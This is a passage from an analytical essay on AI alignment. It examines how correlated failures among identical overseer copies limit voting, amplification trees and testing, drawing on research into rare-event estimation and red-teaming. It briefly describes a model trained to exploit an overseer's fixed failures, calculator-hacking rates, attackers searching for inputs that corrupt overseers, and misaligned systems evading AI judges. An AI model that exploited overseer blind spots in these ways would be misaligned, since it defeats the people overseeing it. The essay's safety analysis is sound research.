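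The disagreement is easier to see in a grid with a row for each agent and a column for each question. Christiano assumed that failures fill whole rows, so a bad agent fails on every question, but most agents in each column are good and can outvote it. With a failure set, the failures fill whole columns instead. Each agent is good on nearly every question, but all of them fail on the questions in the set, so voting can't correct the error.

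The first commenter worked out that the second pattern belonged to security amplification, but was still puzzled by the first. The commenter did not see why an agent would turn bad altogether for reasons unrelated to anything it had read, or where ε would come from if the overseer reads only inputs so small that they are always safe. Christiano's example of an urge that strikes on one day in a million is one possible answer. But most of the failures people worry about, such as a persuasive argument or a credible threat, begin with an input.

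His reply is consistent, but it depends heavily on security amplification, the other half of the programme. Security amplification would only have to bring θ(x) well below one half on dangerous questions, because voting could then correct the remaining failures. Without it, the three-agent scheme still fails on the same set of questions.

### Whether discussion gets round the limit

The formula does not apply directly to copies who talk to one another, because they are not simply casting votes, but it does apply to groups of them. Three copies who deliberate and return one answer amount to a single larger agent, with its own failure probability on each question. If many such groups are asked and the majority answer is taken, the error rate again approaches a floor, which is now the share of questions on which a group usually fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann similarly treat deliberation as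 something that may turn difficult problems into easy ones, and so raise the limit on accuracy without removing it.

In ordinary groups, discussion should often lower the failure probability where it was high, because people bring different information and methods and can share them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that groups without diversity gain little from deliberating, since their members already know similar things and reason in similar ways. Identical copies are the extreme case, because all they can add to each other's thinking is what differs by chance, as when one copy happens to think of a tramline and another of a deep tunnel.

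Theoretical results on language models are also discouraging. Anchan and Sen cite a proof by Choi and colleagues that, under certain conditions, debate leaves the agents' expected belief unchanged from the first round, though they note that this does not determine how accurate the final decisions will be. They also cite work by Liu and colleagues in which correlated errors make debate converge on shared mistakes.

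Comparing the agents' reasoning works better than counting their answers. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) arranged the agents' reasoning into a tree, found the steps where it diverged, and had another model judge which branch had the better evidence. When most agents are wrong but at least one is right, a majority vote fails by definition. The auditing method solved 65% of such problems on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 82% on harder problems from the AMC competitions.

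Even so, overall accuracy with the auditor was at most about 25% on the AMC problems, up from 19% with a majority vote. The agents were small models, and presumably none of them proposed the right answer to most of the missed problems, so the auditor could not recover it.

The best case for comparing arguments is a perfect judge, who always recognises a sound answer when one is present. This judge fails only if all k copies fail, which happens with probability θ(x)^k and shrinks to zero as k grows whenever θ(x) is below 1. With 21 proposals, a perfect judge would fail less than 1% of the time on the second overseer's questions with θ = 0.8, which a majority vote keeps getting wrong however many copies are added. Comparing arguments can therefore lower the floor on the error rate from the share of questions with θ(x) above one half to the share in the failure set, which may be much smaller.

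But if the judge is another copy of the overseer, they will read the competing answers along with the question, and those answers may include the argument that misled the other copies. If that argument also persuades the judge, they will reject the one sound answer.

After the first round on a question in the failure set, the copies have no sound answer to discuss. Deliberation could still help if the error was honest, because a message from another copy changes the input. A copy who always gets x wrong may do better with x followed by "check the units". But someone has to think of sending that message. The designers could arrange this by telling one copy to look for errors or by showing it only part of the question. Any improvement would then come from the new input, not from adding copies that read the original question.

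## What a fixed failure set does to a whole tree

Every copy of the overseer gets a question in the failure set wrong, but that question can harm an amplification tree only if it is asked there. When the overseer is deterministic, a given top question always leads to the same subquestions and the same answers, so its tree is either always sound or always faulty. Any probability we assign to the tree being faulty describes our uncertainty about which questions will arise and which of them the overseer gets wrong.

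This changes what we need to count. If every node has its own independent chance p of lapsing, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of nodes. With a deterministic overseer, the second node to ask a question adds no risk, because it will give the same answer as the first. The number that matters is D, the number of distinct questions in the tree. If the failure set covers a fraction q of the questions that might arise, and the D questions are independent draws from them, then

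P(no failures) = (1 − q)^D ≈ e^(−qD)

The expected number of failures in a tree of N nodes is still qN, because each node has the same chance q of receiving a bad question, whatever the other nodes receive.

### A trillion nodes

In a tree with 10¹² nodes and a failure set that covers one question in a billion (q = 10⁻⁹), the expected number of failed nodes is 1,000. If the failures were independent lapses at the same rate, the chance of a tree with no failures would be e^(−1,000), or about one in 10⁴³⁴. A deterministic overseer does just as badly if all trillion questions are distinct and independently drawn.

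Now suppose the tree contains only 10⁸ distinct questions, each appearing at 10⁴ nodes. On average, 0.1 of these questions belong to the failure set, so the tree has no failures with probability e^(−0.1), or about 90%. In most of the remaining cases, exactly one question belongs to the set, and all 10,000 nodes where it appears fail in the same way. The chance that two or more questions belong to the set is about 0.5%. The expected number of failed nodes is still 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000.

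| Distinct questions | Times each is asked | Chance of a clean tree | Average failures if the tree is not clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 1 | About one in 10⁴³⁴ | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁰ | 100 | About one in 22,000 | 1,000 |
| 10⁹ | 1,000 | 37% | 1,600 |
| 10⁸ | 10,000 | 90% | 10,500 |
| 10⁶ | 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1,000,000 |

A tree with 1,000 expected failures can therefore be certain to contain about 1,000 errors or almost certain to contain none, so the average alone isn't enough to tell which.

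The calculation for the deterministic overseer assumes that θ(x) is always 0 or 1, and that nodes asking the same question start in the same state and receive exactly the same input. It also assumes that a failed node matters wherever it sits in the tree. Finally, it assumes that the distinct questions are independent draws, which is the assumption I would trust least in practice.

Questions in a real tree cluster by subject. An overseer who misunderstands tunnelling will fail on thousands of differently worded questions about tunnels. Suppose the trillion questions are all distinct but fall into 10⁸ topics of 10⁴ questions each, and the overseer fails on all or none of the questions in each topic. The results are then the same as if each of 10⁸ questions came up 10⁴ times. So D is the number of separate opportunities to go wrong, which may be far smaller than the number of different wordings.

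A failed node may also ask subquestions that a sound one never would, particularly if it has stopped acting in good faith. This could raise the number of failures well above the figures in the table. It doesn't change the chance of a clean tree, which depends only on what happens before any node fails.

### How much a tree repeats itself

Splitting questions tends to produce repeated subquestions, because the pieces lose the context that made the original unusual. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano gives the example of "when did this event happen?" That subquestion could come up at one node when the question is whether the event helped cause the Great Depression, and at another when the question is whether it resulted from the Spanish flu.

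Christiano's low-bandwidth overseer can respond only to the billion most common queries, so D cannot exceed 10⁹, however large the tree grows. If each of those queries has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of belonging to the failure set, there is a 37% chance that none of them does, in which case a tree of any size contains no failures. If lapses were independent instead, a large enough tree would be practically certain to contain a failure. This is probably the best reliability argument for identical copies.

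However, the benefit disappears quickly if some nodes ask unusual questions. Suppose 99% of the trillion nodes choose from a million common questions, while the other 1% each ask a unique question. The tree still has about 10¹⁰ distinct questions, and its chance of being clean is about one in 22,000. Ordinary research may well look like this, since few other nodes will need to know the cost of a particular tunnel.

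The design of the tree also affects how often inputs repeat. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes such systems as repeated calls to a single function, H. In one simple scheme, each call receives the problem x, the number of calls remaining and the previous partial answer. With three calls, this gives

f(x, n=3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The problem is the same in all three calls, but the full inputs differ, so the overseer could fail on one and succeed on the next. In the recursive scheme, each call may make further calls up to a shared limit. If the overseer can see in each call how much of the limit remains, two calls will rarely have identical inputs, even when the question is the same.

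Such differences may not affect whether the overseer fails. An argument that persuades her when she has 500 calls left will presumably persuade her when she has 499. So a counter in the input can prevent a system from recognising repeats without making the failures any more independent.

### Reruns and stored answers

If a deterministic tree gives a bad answer, running it again gives the same bad answer, with the same 10,000 nodes failing. When two runs agree, the operator learns that the machinery works but gets no evidence about whether the answer is sound.

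If lapses are instead random and independent, two runs would each contain about 1,000 failures, almost always at different nodes. A given node fails in both runs with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so the expected number of shared failures across a trillion nodes is 10⁻⁶. As long as both runs contain the same questions, comparing them node by node exposes practically every lapse. Comparing only the top answers would be much less useful, since failures have spoiled both runs.

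Using identical copies can therefore make a clean run much more likely, but repeating a bad run cannot fix it. Which effect matters more depends on what else the operator can do about a bad run. An operator who can check the final answer independently might accept a 10% chance of failure, because they could recognise a bad result. They would not have that protection if they had planned to check the answer by repeating the run.

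The operator can also store the answer to each question and reuse it. The tree with 10⁸ distinct questions then needs 10⁸ answers instead of 10¹², and the result is the same because a fresh copy would have given the stored answer anyway. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* considers an extreme case, in which a giant lookup table of human responses to simple questions might produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour if used enough times. Changing one bad entry in a table also corrects all 10,000 nodes that use it, although somebody must first find the entry and know a better answer.

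If an overseer lapses at random, storing the overseer's answers can turn a lapse into a fixed failure. Suppose each answer has a one-in-a-billion chance of being a lapse, and the system stores the first answer it gets to each of the 10⁸ questions. There is a 90% chance that the stored answers contain no lapses. Otherwise, they usually contain one, which the system reuses at 10,000 nodes even though the overseer would almost certainly answer correctly if asked again.

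The remedy is to ask three copies for each entry and store the majority answer. This takes 3 × 10⁸ answers, a tiny fraction of a trillion, and cuts the expected number of lapses in the table from 0.1 to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Entries in the failure set stay wrong and are part of the voting floor.

Repeated failures can also mislead the nodes above them. A node that receives ten reports based on the same wrong estimate of tunnelling costs may treat them as ten independent confirmations. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) lists weighing correlated evidence among the important research tasks that are hard to supervise. It warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI systems' outputs more correlated than people's.

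### Möhn's injected failures

A trained model, unlike a lookup table, generalises from the answers it has seen, so it may not reproduce every failure of its overseer. Richard Möhn, with funding from Christiano, tried to measure this. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, he proposed to take the amplification system that Christiano and colleagues built in 2018, deliberately make its overseer fail, and see how the overall failure rate changed. He also planned a version that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of examples. He wanted to find out whether, in practice, iterated amplification needs a separate step for reliability amplification.

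*Training a tiny SupAmp model on easy tasks* reports Möhn's first experiments, which used little data and short training runs. He was encouraged that the model X learned to be more reliable than its overseer, which was H′ (the imitation of the human) assisted by X. He acknowledged that the small scale yielded few insights and that his mistakes had made some of the other results useless. He left alignment research in 2020.

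He doesn't specify in his summary whether the injected failures were random or tied to particular questions, which affects how to interpret the encouraging result. If they were random, the result is roughly what one would expect, because a model that sees many answers to similar questions, most of them correct, can learn the usual answer and ignore the occasional wrong one, much as a majority vote would.

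If the failures were tied to particular questions, the result would be more interesting, but it would still depend on whether the failures followed a pattern. Imagine an overseer who adds correctly except that she always gets 37 + 58 wrong. A small model trained on her answers will probably learn to add correctly, including that sum. If she forgets to carry whenever the units add up to more than nine, the model will learn the same mistake. A person's failures are more likely to resemble the second case, since someone who falls for one argument tends to fall for others like it. Möhn's result is weak evidence that training can remove chance errors, and little evidence about whether it can remove a failure set.

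The distinction matters even more for reinforcement learning. Christiano pointed out in 2016 that this kind of training already dilutes random failures. If the overseer fails 1% of the time and rewards run from 0 to 1, random failures change the average reward for any action by at most 0.01, and the model should still avoid very bad actions. A fixed failure doesn't average out. If the overseer always approves of a particular bad answer, the model receives the full reward every time it gives that answer, and training reinforces it. The model may end up finding the overseer's failures even though no one intended it to.

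### Accidental and chosen inputs

A failure rate of one in a billion applies to questions that arise in the ordinary course of work, not to questions that somebody has picked because the overseer fails on them. Anyone who knows one input in the failure set can use it against every copy in every tree that relies on that overseer, and it will work each time. An attacker with access to a copy can test inputs in private until they find one that works. They must still get that input to a node intact, and Christiano hoped to prevent this by splitting inputs into small pieces.

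If lapses are independent and every question has the same one-in-a-billion chance of causing one, an attacker can't improve the odds by choosing questions carefully. A fixed failure set has a weakness similar to that of a checksum, a short number calculated from a computer file. A checksum reveals most accidental damage, but someone who alters the file deliberately can often calculate a new checksum to match.

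Even a weak bias toward dangerous questions can greatly lower the chance of a clean run. Christiano suspected that people who made a little effort to find attacks would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as people who sampled queries at random. In the tree with 10⁸ distinct questions, a tenfold increase in the rate of bad questions lowers the chance of a clean run from 90% to 37%. A hundredfold increase lowers it to one in 22,000, and a thousandfold increase makes it negligible.

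Udell argued in 2022 that inputs that could turn an overseer against the project almost certainly exist. Natural selection produced the human brain without any guarantee of security. People have considered only a tiny fraction of the ideas that a short text can express, and he thought it would be remarkable if they had already found all the most powerful ones. He accepted that such inputs are hard to find, but believed a system with enormous computing power could plausibly encounter them.

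The first part of this argument is convincing, but strings that corrupt the overseer can exist without a tree being likely to meet one by accident. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 280 letters and spaces. If one in 10³⁰⁰ of them could corrupt the overseer, there would be more than 10¹⁰⁰ such strings. Yet a tree that drew a trillion strings at random would have a chance of about one in 10²⁸⁸ of meeting any of them, so the danger depends on how the tree chooses its questions.

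In Udell's analogy, someone who reads library books at random is much less likely to be converted to an ideology than someone whose reading list comes from a person trying to convert them. He was somewhat reassured that centuries of human thought have produced few texts that can convert people like this. But he was not reassured about computer searches, which can reach ideas that no person would have thought of. A node that runs an unrestricted search might therefore accidentally produce the kind of text an attacker would use.

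### Patterns that reinforce themselves

One commenter thought Udell had the wrong picture of these failures. The commenter argued that isolated adversarial inputs are almost impossible to eliminate but may not matter much unless a powerful adversary is searching for them. The commenter's bigger concern was attractors, which in dynamical systems theory are states that a system tends to return to after a small disturbance. In a tree, an attractor could be a kind of message that leads whoever reads it to write another of the same kind.

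The commenter's examples include a very sad text that makes its reader write sadly, a joke too funny not to share, and an apparent solution to the whole problem that seems important to pass on. These patterns survive small changes, and a seductive conspiracy theory can survive any number of paraphrases. A string of nonsense that happened to impair the overseer's judgement would be a poor attractor, because a node that paraphrased it would probably destroy its effect.

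Such patterns undermine the assumption that questions are independent draws, since one failure makes others more likely further down the tree. Suppose each affected node asks ten subquestions, and each subquestion has a 5% chance of passing the pattern on. Each affected node then passes it to an average of 0.5 others, and the expected total, including the first node, is two. If the chance is 20%, each affected node passes the pattern to two others on average, and the expected total after six more levels is 127. Those nodes may all have received different questions, so a search for repeated inputs would not reveal what connects them.

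Patterns can also spread up the tree, because each node reads the answers to its subquestions before writing its own. A node that reads careful answers may be more likely to write a careful answer itself, and this habit could become established in a tree as easily as a harmful one.

Udell was persuaded that isolated adversarial inputs would be less of a problem as long as the tree did not create adversaries of its own. That condition may be hard to meet. Christiano had already warned that a large group of copies puts selection pressure on the patterns that spread through it, and that some of those patterns might come to pursue their own goals.

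The commenter did see one advantage, which is that changes to the system are more likely to remove failures of this kind. A designer could give nodes more time, alter their instructions or limit what they pass to one another. Because every copy receives the same instructions, changing a single sentence could remove a pattern of failures throughout the tree or introduce a new one.

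## Whether the failure set can be mapped

A designer who wants to remove an overseer's failures must first find the questions that cause them. This looks possible with a deterministic overseer, because she fails on the same questions every time. A tester who finds such a question once can correct or block it in every tree that uses her.

The argument for mapping the failure set depends on five premises: the set is fixed, the possible inputs are finite, testers can try all of them or enough to draw conclusions about the rest, testers can recognise a failure when they see one, and repairing one failure creates no others. If all five were true, designers could find and repair all of an overseer's failures before relying on her, which nobody can do with an ordinary employee.

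Designers can keep the failure set fixed by testing and using copies from one snapshot, but an overseer frozen this way never learns anything new, including about her own mistakes. Iterated amplification also trains a new version of its model in every round, so a map of one version's failures may not apply to the next.

### Listing every input

No physical process could try all of the roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 280 letters and spaces, so it doesn't help much that the number of possible inputs is finite. A complete list of failures is feasible only if the overseer reads very little at a time, which is the idea behind the low-bandwidth overseer.

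Christiano tried to estimate how many queries people would have to draw at random before they found an attack, meaning a query that turned a careful, well-briefed overseer against the project. At one query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, one person gets through about 200,000 a year, and ten people get through two million. If a little ingenuity let them find attacks fifty times as often as by chance, their two million queries would be equivalent to 10⁸ random ones. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random queries would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. He didn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. These figures were intuitions, and he had not run the search.

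*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) estimates how much an overseer could read if her set of possible inputs were one of these sizes.

| What the overseer reads | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English text | 10 | 38 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |

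Typical English goes further than arbitrary words because most sequences of words never occur in it.

Saunders argued that a lookup table could replace a low-bandwidth overseer, so a tree that could not do a task by consulting the table any number of times could not do it with the overseer either. The table is also the best case for mapping the failure set. At Christiano's pace, a thousand people could go through 10⁸ entries in six months. A billion copies, each answering one question per second, would need about 30 trillion years to go through 10³⁰ entries.

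The limit has to cover everything a copy reads, including the replies to her own subquestions. If she may read three messages, each from a list of 10⁸ possibilities, there are 10²⁴ possible combinations. The combinations matter because, as a commenter on Udell's essay explained, a short message doesn't have to persuade anyone by itself if it can lead the reader to ask a question whose answer continues the persuasion.

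Nobody needs to map the large questions if the tree always breaks them into small ones before a copy reads them. Christiano made this more precise by defining the complexity of a query Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability that a person who picks queries at random would pick Q. A query that turns up once in 10⁸ draws has a complexity of about 27 bits. Christiano hoped that a group could reduce any question to pieces less complex than the simplest attack.

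Splitting a question makes it simpler only if each part discards enough information. In Christiano's model, people produce half of their random queries by thinking of a larger query and picking one of its N subqueries. A subquery is then simpler than its parent if the chance of guessing the parent from it is at most 1/(2N). With 16 subqueries the limit is one in 32, so each must discard about five bits. "When did this event happen?" easily discards that much, since it could have come from thousands of larger questions. A request to assess one particular argument in full does not, because it contains nearly everything in the original. Christiano said this definition of simplicity was surely wrong but expected that people could find a better one.

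### What a short list costs

Wei Dai's example of translation shows what an overseer loses when she reads so little. Someone who has seen many English phrases alongside their French versions may translate well without being able to explain how. She can use this skill only on a whole sentence, so she can't divide the work among copies who each see a word or two. Christiano accepted this loss, and expected that after enough rounds the group might know no French and could only recommend consulting a dictionary.

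Wei Dai's objection, as Saunders reports it, extends beyond languages to all the tacit knowledge that people use when they see a whole task. Saunders concluded that the AI would no longer learn from humans how to reason. Instead, people would have to work out explicit methods of reasoning in advance, including for hard philosophical questions, and the AI would learn those. This undermines much of the reason for choosing a trusted person, because her common sense and her feeling for what other people want depend on seeing the whole situation.

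Christiano had some evidence that small pieces can be more useful than one might expect. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows. One says it is a cat because it has pointed ears, then defends the claim about the ears by describing two lines that meet at 60 degrees, and so on, until they are disputing a single pixel, which the judge may look at. He thought the honest debater could win quite easily. But the debaters had seen the whole picture, which no one in a tree of low-bandwidth overseers does.

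An overseer who can read a page of text has far too many possible inputs to list, so testers can only try some of them and reason about the rest. An overseer with few enough possible inputs to list may be unable to do the work.

### Testing a sample

Suppose testers draw n questions at random, in the same proportions as the tree will ask them, and the overseer answers every one soundly. If she fails on a fraction q of questions, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives

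q ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

After 10⁸ clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is three in 100 million, so a tree with 10¹² distinct questions could still contain 30,000 failures. Lowering the limit to one expected failure in the tree would take 3 × 10¹² clean tests. That is three times the number of questions in the tree, so the testers would do better to check the tree's own answers.

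Engineers have faced this obstacle with software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single test specimen would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 specimens tested in parallel, the first failure would take about 114 years, and a statistically satisfactory test, which needs about three failures, would take 342 years. The paper quotes Bev Littlewood, who wrote in 1989 that even if a system were this reliable, nobody could confirm it in an acceptable time.

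The length of testing is less of an obstacle for a simulated overseer than for an aircraft, because far more than 10,000 copies could run at the same time, each answering a different question. But somebody must still judge all the answers. Butler and Finelli mention this in a footnote, where they call it very optimistic to assume that testing could run a thousand times faster than normal operation.

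The 3/n limit also applies only if the test questions are drawn from the same distribution as the questions in use. Suppose an overseer misunderstands tunnelling, and the questions she gets wrong as a result make up one in 10¹⁰ of a broad set of test questions. There is a 99% chance that 10⁸ tests will find no failures. But if those questions make up one in a thousand of the questions in a tree about public transport, 10,000 nodes will contain about ten failures. An attacker who chooses the questions can make the failure rate in use as far above the tested rate as the failure set allows.

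OpenAI has tried to draw its tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, and had a new model write one. They then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates with those seen after release. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five. For GPT-5.4, the worst prediction was for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which they expected in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases and found in 35.2.

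Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and the real environment, such as how the model's tools behaved. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, even though the conversations came from users of an older model. This is encouraging for a tree, whose designers could record the subquestions from trial runs and put them to a revised overseer. But the study's threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about three in 100,000, and failures at that rate would occur about 30 million times in a trillion questions.

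### Inferring failures nobody has seen

Testers could find rarer failures if the results on questions they had tried gave some warning about the ones they had not. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found such a warning in language models. For each query, they measured the probability that a model would show a given harmful behaviour, such as explaining how to make chlorine gas. This probability is θ(x) if the harmful behaviour counts as the failure. The highest probability in a small set of queries may be tiny, but it grows in a regular way as the set gets larger.

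The method takes the ten highest probabilities in the small set of queries and converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries scoring higher, these scores often fell close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the highest probability to expect in a larger set. When 900 queries were used to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The tests included sets up to a thousand times larger than the original.

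This method can't work directly on a deterministic overseer, because her θ(x) is 0 or 1 on every question. A thousand tests without a failure produce a thousand zeros, so there is no line to extrapolate. Like the 3/n limit, the method also assumes that earlier and later questions come from the same distribution.

A tester might avoid the problem of the zeros by scoring how bad each answer is. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, using models that always chose the most probable token. They scored responses by length or repetitiveness, then repeatedly kept the worst-scoring prompts and generated variations on them until the scores passed a chosen threshold. If each step keeps the worst tenth, a prompt drawn at random from the original set has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing a threshold that takes six steps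 to reach. The procedure needed as few as 200 calls to the model. But the probabilities apply to an artificial set of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in actual use.

Honest mistakes often come in degrees, since a cost estimate can be wrong by 5% or by a factor of ten. It is less clear that persuasion does. An overseer close to accepting a terrible argument may show increasing sympathy for it, which a tester could score, or she may answer normally until she reads the version that persuades her.

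Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that might work even when nobody can find a single failure. They used very small models that always chose the most probable token, and estimated how often random inputs would make a model produce a particular token. They first used about four billion runs to find tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs to estimate those probabilities.

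One approach, importance sampling, draws more of the suspicious inputs and then corrects for the oversampling. If testers ask about tunnels a thousand times as often as the tree does, they count each failure on a tunnel question as a thousandth of a failure. The other approach records the numbers inside the model as it processes ordinary inputs, without searching for failures. It splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part as though the two were independent, so 65,536 real runs yield about four billion imaginary ones, some of which may produce the rare token.

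Importance sampling gave better estimates, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling depends on finding inputs that cause the failure, and Wu and Hilton describe a case where nobody can find such an input. A program outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled number of 256 bits. Although nobody can find an input that produces a particular hash, anyone can easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. An overseer might likewise have failures that no search would find, but someone could use knowledge of how she works to estimate how often they happen. That estimate would help a designer decide whether to use her, but not which questions to block.

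A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), reports that the search method is especially weak on the rarest failures. It often finds no example and returns an estimate of zero, which a careless reader could take for safety. The paper introduces a method that moves in stages through the model's internal activations, and this method often did best when overestimates and underestimates were treated as about equally bad. When underestimates were treated as much worse, the older method of recombining parts could do better, because it tends to overestimate. A designer choosing an overseer for important work would probably accept that bias. These methods need access to the model's internals, which developers have for a trained imitator of the overseer. However, the experiments covered only tiny transformers and single tokens.

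### Failures that share a cause

A map doesn't have to list every question that causes a failure if it can describe what those questions have in common. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) came close to a complete map for a narrow set of questions. They varied the names and numbers in nine school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. They ran three language models on every version and collected at least 16 answers to each.

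In the clearest cases, a single detail appeared in 81% to 86% of a model's failures on a problem. One problem asked how many of a juggler's golf balls were blue, where half of the juggler's 168 balls were golf balls. gpt-oss-20b made 82% of its errors on this problem when the blue fraction was 2/7. In one typical answer, it calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 instead of 24. When Kim and colleagues took majority votes over repeated answers, the remaining failures became more concentrated, because voting removed chance slips and left the consistent errors.

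They then used early failures to direct later tests towards the suspicious values. In the best case, this matched the precision of uniform sampling with 156 times fewer runs. But the procedure can't start until it has found a failure, so if a batch of tests contains none, the next batch is drawn in the same way. They also left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures to study, and a well-chosen overseer would presumably resemble those.

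Regularities of this kind give reason for optimism about honest errors, but testers mapping the failures should be careful about assuming that a question is safe because a similar one was. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to make the new versions more effective. Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, with a probability of about one in a million. The probability was 19% for the worst rewording, which meant much the same thing.

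### Recognising a failure

All these methods require somebody to decide which answers are failures. Identical deterministic copies never disagree. If a copy grades an answer that rests on a bad argument, she will probably believe the argument again and endorse her own mistake.

The testers therefore need a standard from outside the overseer. Kim and colleagues had one, because a formula gives the right answer to every version of a mathematics problem. For other questions, testers might use a historical record, a measurement or a much slower calculation. Disagreement between different people can at least serve as a warning. Testers could check many answers near the bottom of a tree against one of these outside standards, including what a particular tunnel cost to build.

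Questions about values are harder. In the transit example, the designers chose the overseer so that her judgement would settle how much dependability is worth. Suppose she reads an argument and then doubles the weight she gives dependability. She may have learned something or been misled, and the testers have no correct answer to check hers against. They could ask what she would have thought after a month of reflection, but they would then be trusting a different version of her to judge the argument.

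Testers usually have to read the question to judge the overseer's answer, and a misleading argument that persuades a careful overseer may persuade them too. They would then record her wrong answer as sound, and the map would mark that question as safe.

Large tests need automatic judges. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 to label the conversations, and they treat collecting enough conversations and detecting what is wrong in them as separate problems. Angell and colleagues, who also used AI judges, warn that these judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could evade them. If a judge detects only a fraction c of failures, n tests without an alarm limit the failure rate to 3/(cn) instead of 3/n. For a judge that detects one failure in a hundred, 10⁸ tests without an alarm still allow up to three million failures in a trillion questions. If the judge never detects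 some type of failure, no number of tests can limit the rate of that type.

False alarms are a problem too. A judge that wrongly objects to one sound answer in 10,000 will raise 10,000 false alarms in 10⁸ tests. People would have to check every objection to find the few real failures, using the standard that was already scarce.

### Testing an overseer who varies

If an overseer always answers a question the same way, one test shows whether she gets it right, provided the testers can judge the answer. If her answers vary randomly, one correct answer shows only that she can get the question right. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several language models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose its most probable token. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

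The 3/n rule applies again, with n now counting repeats of the same question. To be 95% confident that θ(x) is below 0.001, testers need about 3,000 answers to x with no failures. Doing this for 10⁸ questions takes 3 × 10¹¹ tests, or 1.5 million years of work for one person at Christiano's pace.

Angell and colleagues estimated how often a model gives harmful answers by altering its internal activations to make those answers more common. They then corrected for the change by comparing each answer's probability under the altered and original models. Their estimates matched those from ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires both probabilities for every answer, which a human overseer does not provide.

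Designers who plan to take a majority vote can use a weaker test, since they mainly need to know that θ(x) is below one half. A question with θ(x) = 0.5 gives five clean answers in a row about 3% of the time and twenty in a row about once in a million. Twenty clean answers also give 95% confidence that θ(x) is below about 0.14, which is low enough for a moderate-sized panel to be reliable. Covering 10⁸ questions then takes 2 × 10⁹ tests instead of 3 × 10¹¹, but the weaker test rules out only the questions on which voting would fail.

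### Repairs and rulebooks

A lookup table is easy to repair because changing one entry doesn't change the others. The new answer may lead a node above to ask different questions, but those questions are already in the table and the testers have checked them.

Most other repairs change the overseer. If designers give her new instructions or retrain the model that imitates her, her answers to other questions may also change, and the designers will have run their earlier tests on an overseer they no longer use. Christiano suspected that people could strengthen the overseer against attacks that a search found. Wu and Hilton note that in practice, training a model on the bad inputs found by one search method usually gives only weak protection against those found by another.

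Even when every repair works, the remaining failures become harder to find. Butler and Finelli examined data from an experiment in which programmers repaired a program each time it failed. Its failure rate per input fell from 98% to 11% after one repair, to 0.26% after two and to 0.08% after five. By extending the trend, they estimated that if the program handled one input a minute, reducing failures to one in a billion hours would take about 17 repairs. Just finding the last fault would take about 22 billion tests, or 42 years at a thousand times the normal speed.

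Designers could instead list the questions that cause failures and forbid them, but a slight rewording may get past the list. Udell's rulebooks exclude whole classes of questions, so nobody has to find the dangerous ones within each class. He would forbid the overseer to run an unrestricted search over possible computations, and might have her reply that she cannot safely answer any question about politics or decision theory, the field where he expected to find the most credible threats. He accepted that the rules would also exclude many harmless questions, and was willing to give up some capability for safety.

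To apply the rules, someone still has to decide which class a question belongs to, which usually means reading it. Saunders suggested to Udell that two AI assistants could debate whether a question was too manipulative for the overseer to see. The judge of that debate would learn a lot about the question, though perhaps not its exact words.

A commenter doubted that a trained model would keep to the rules. The overseer might never face a strong reason to break them during training, so her examples would not show the model what to do if it faced one. The commenter added that a sensible person would sometimes be right to overrule any fixed set of rules. Udell agreed that the model would have difficulty making the right inference in such cases, and said he had come to think the whole approach depended on very good tools for inspecting models.

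Another commenter asked whether excluding politics meant giving up the system's help with moral and social progress. Udell thought it did, and was content to leave that work to a later system. He was more worried about decision theory, because researchers may need it to finish the alignment work they would be using the tree for.

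## How much randomness in one overseer helps

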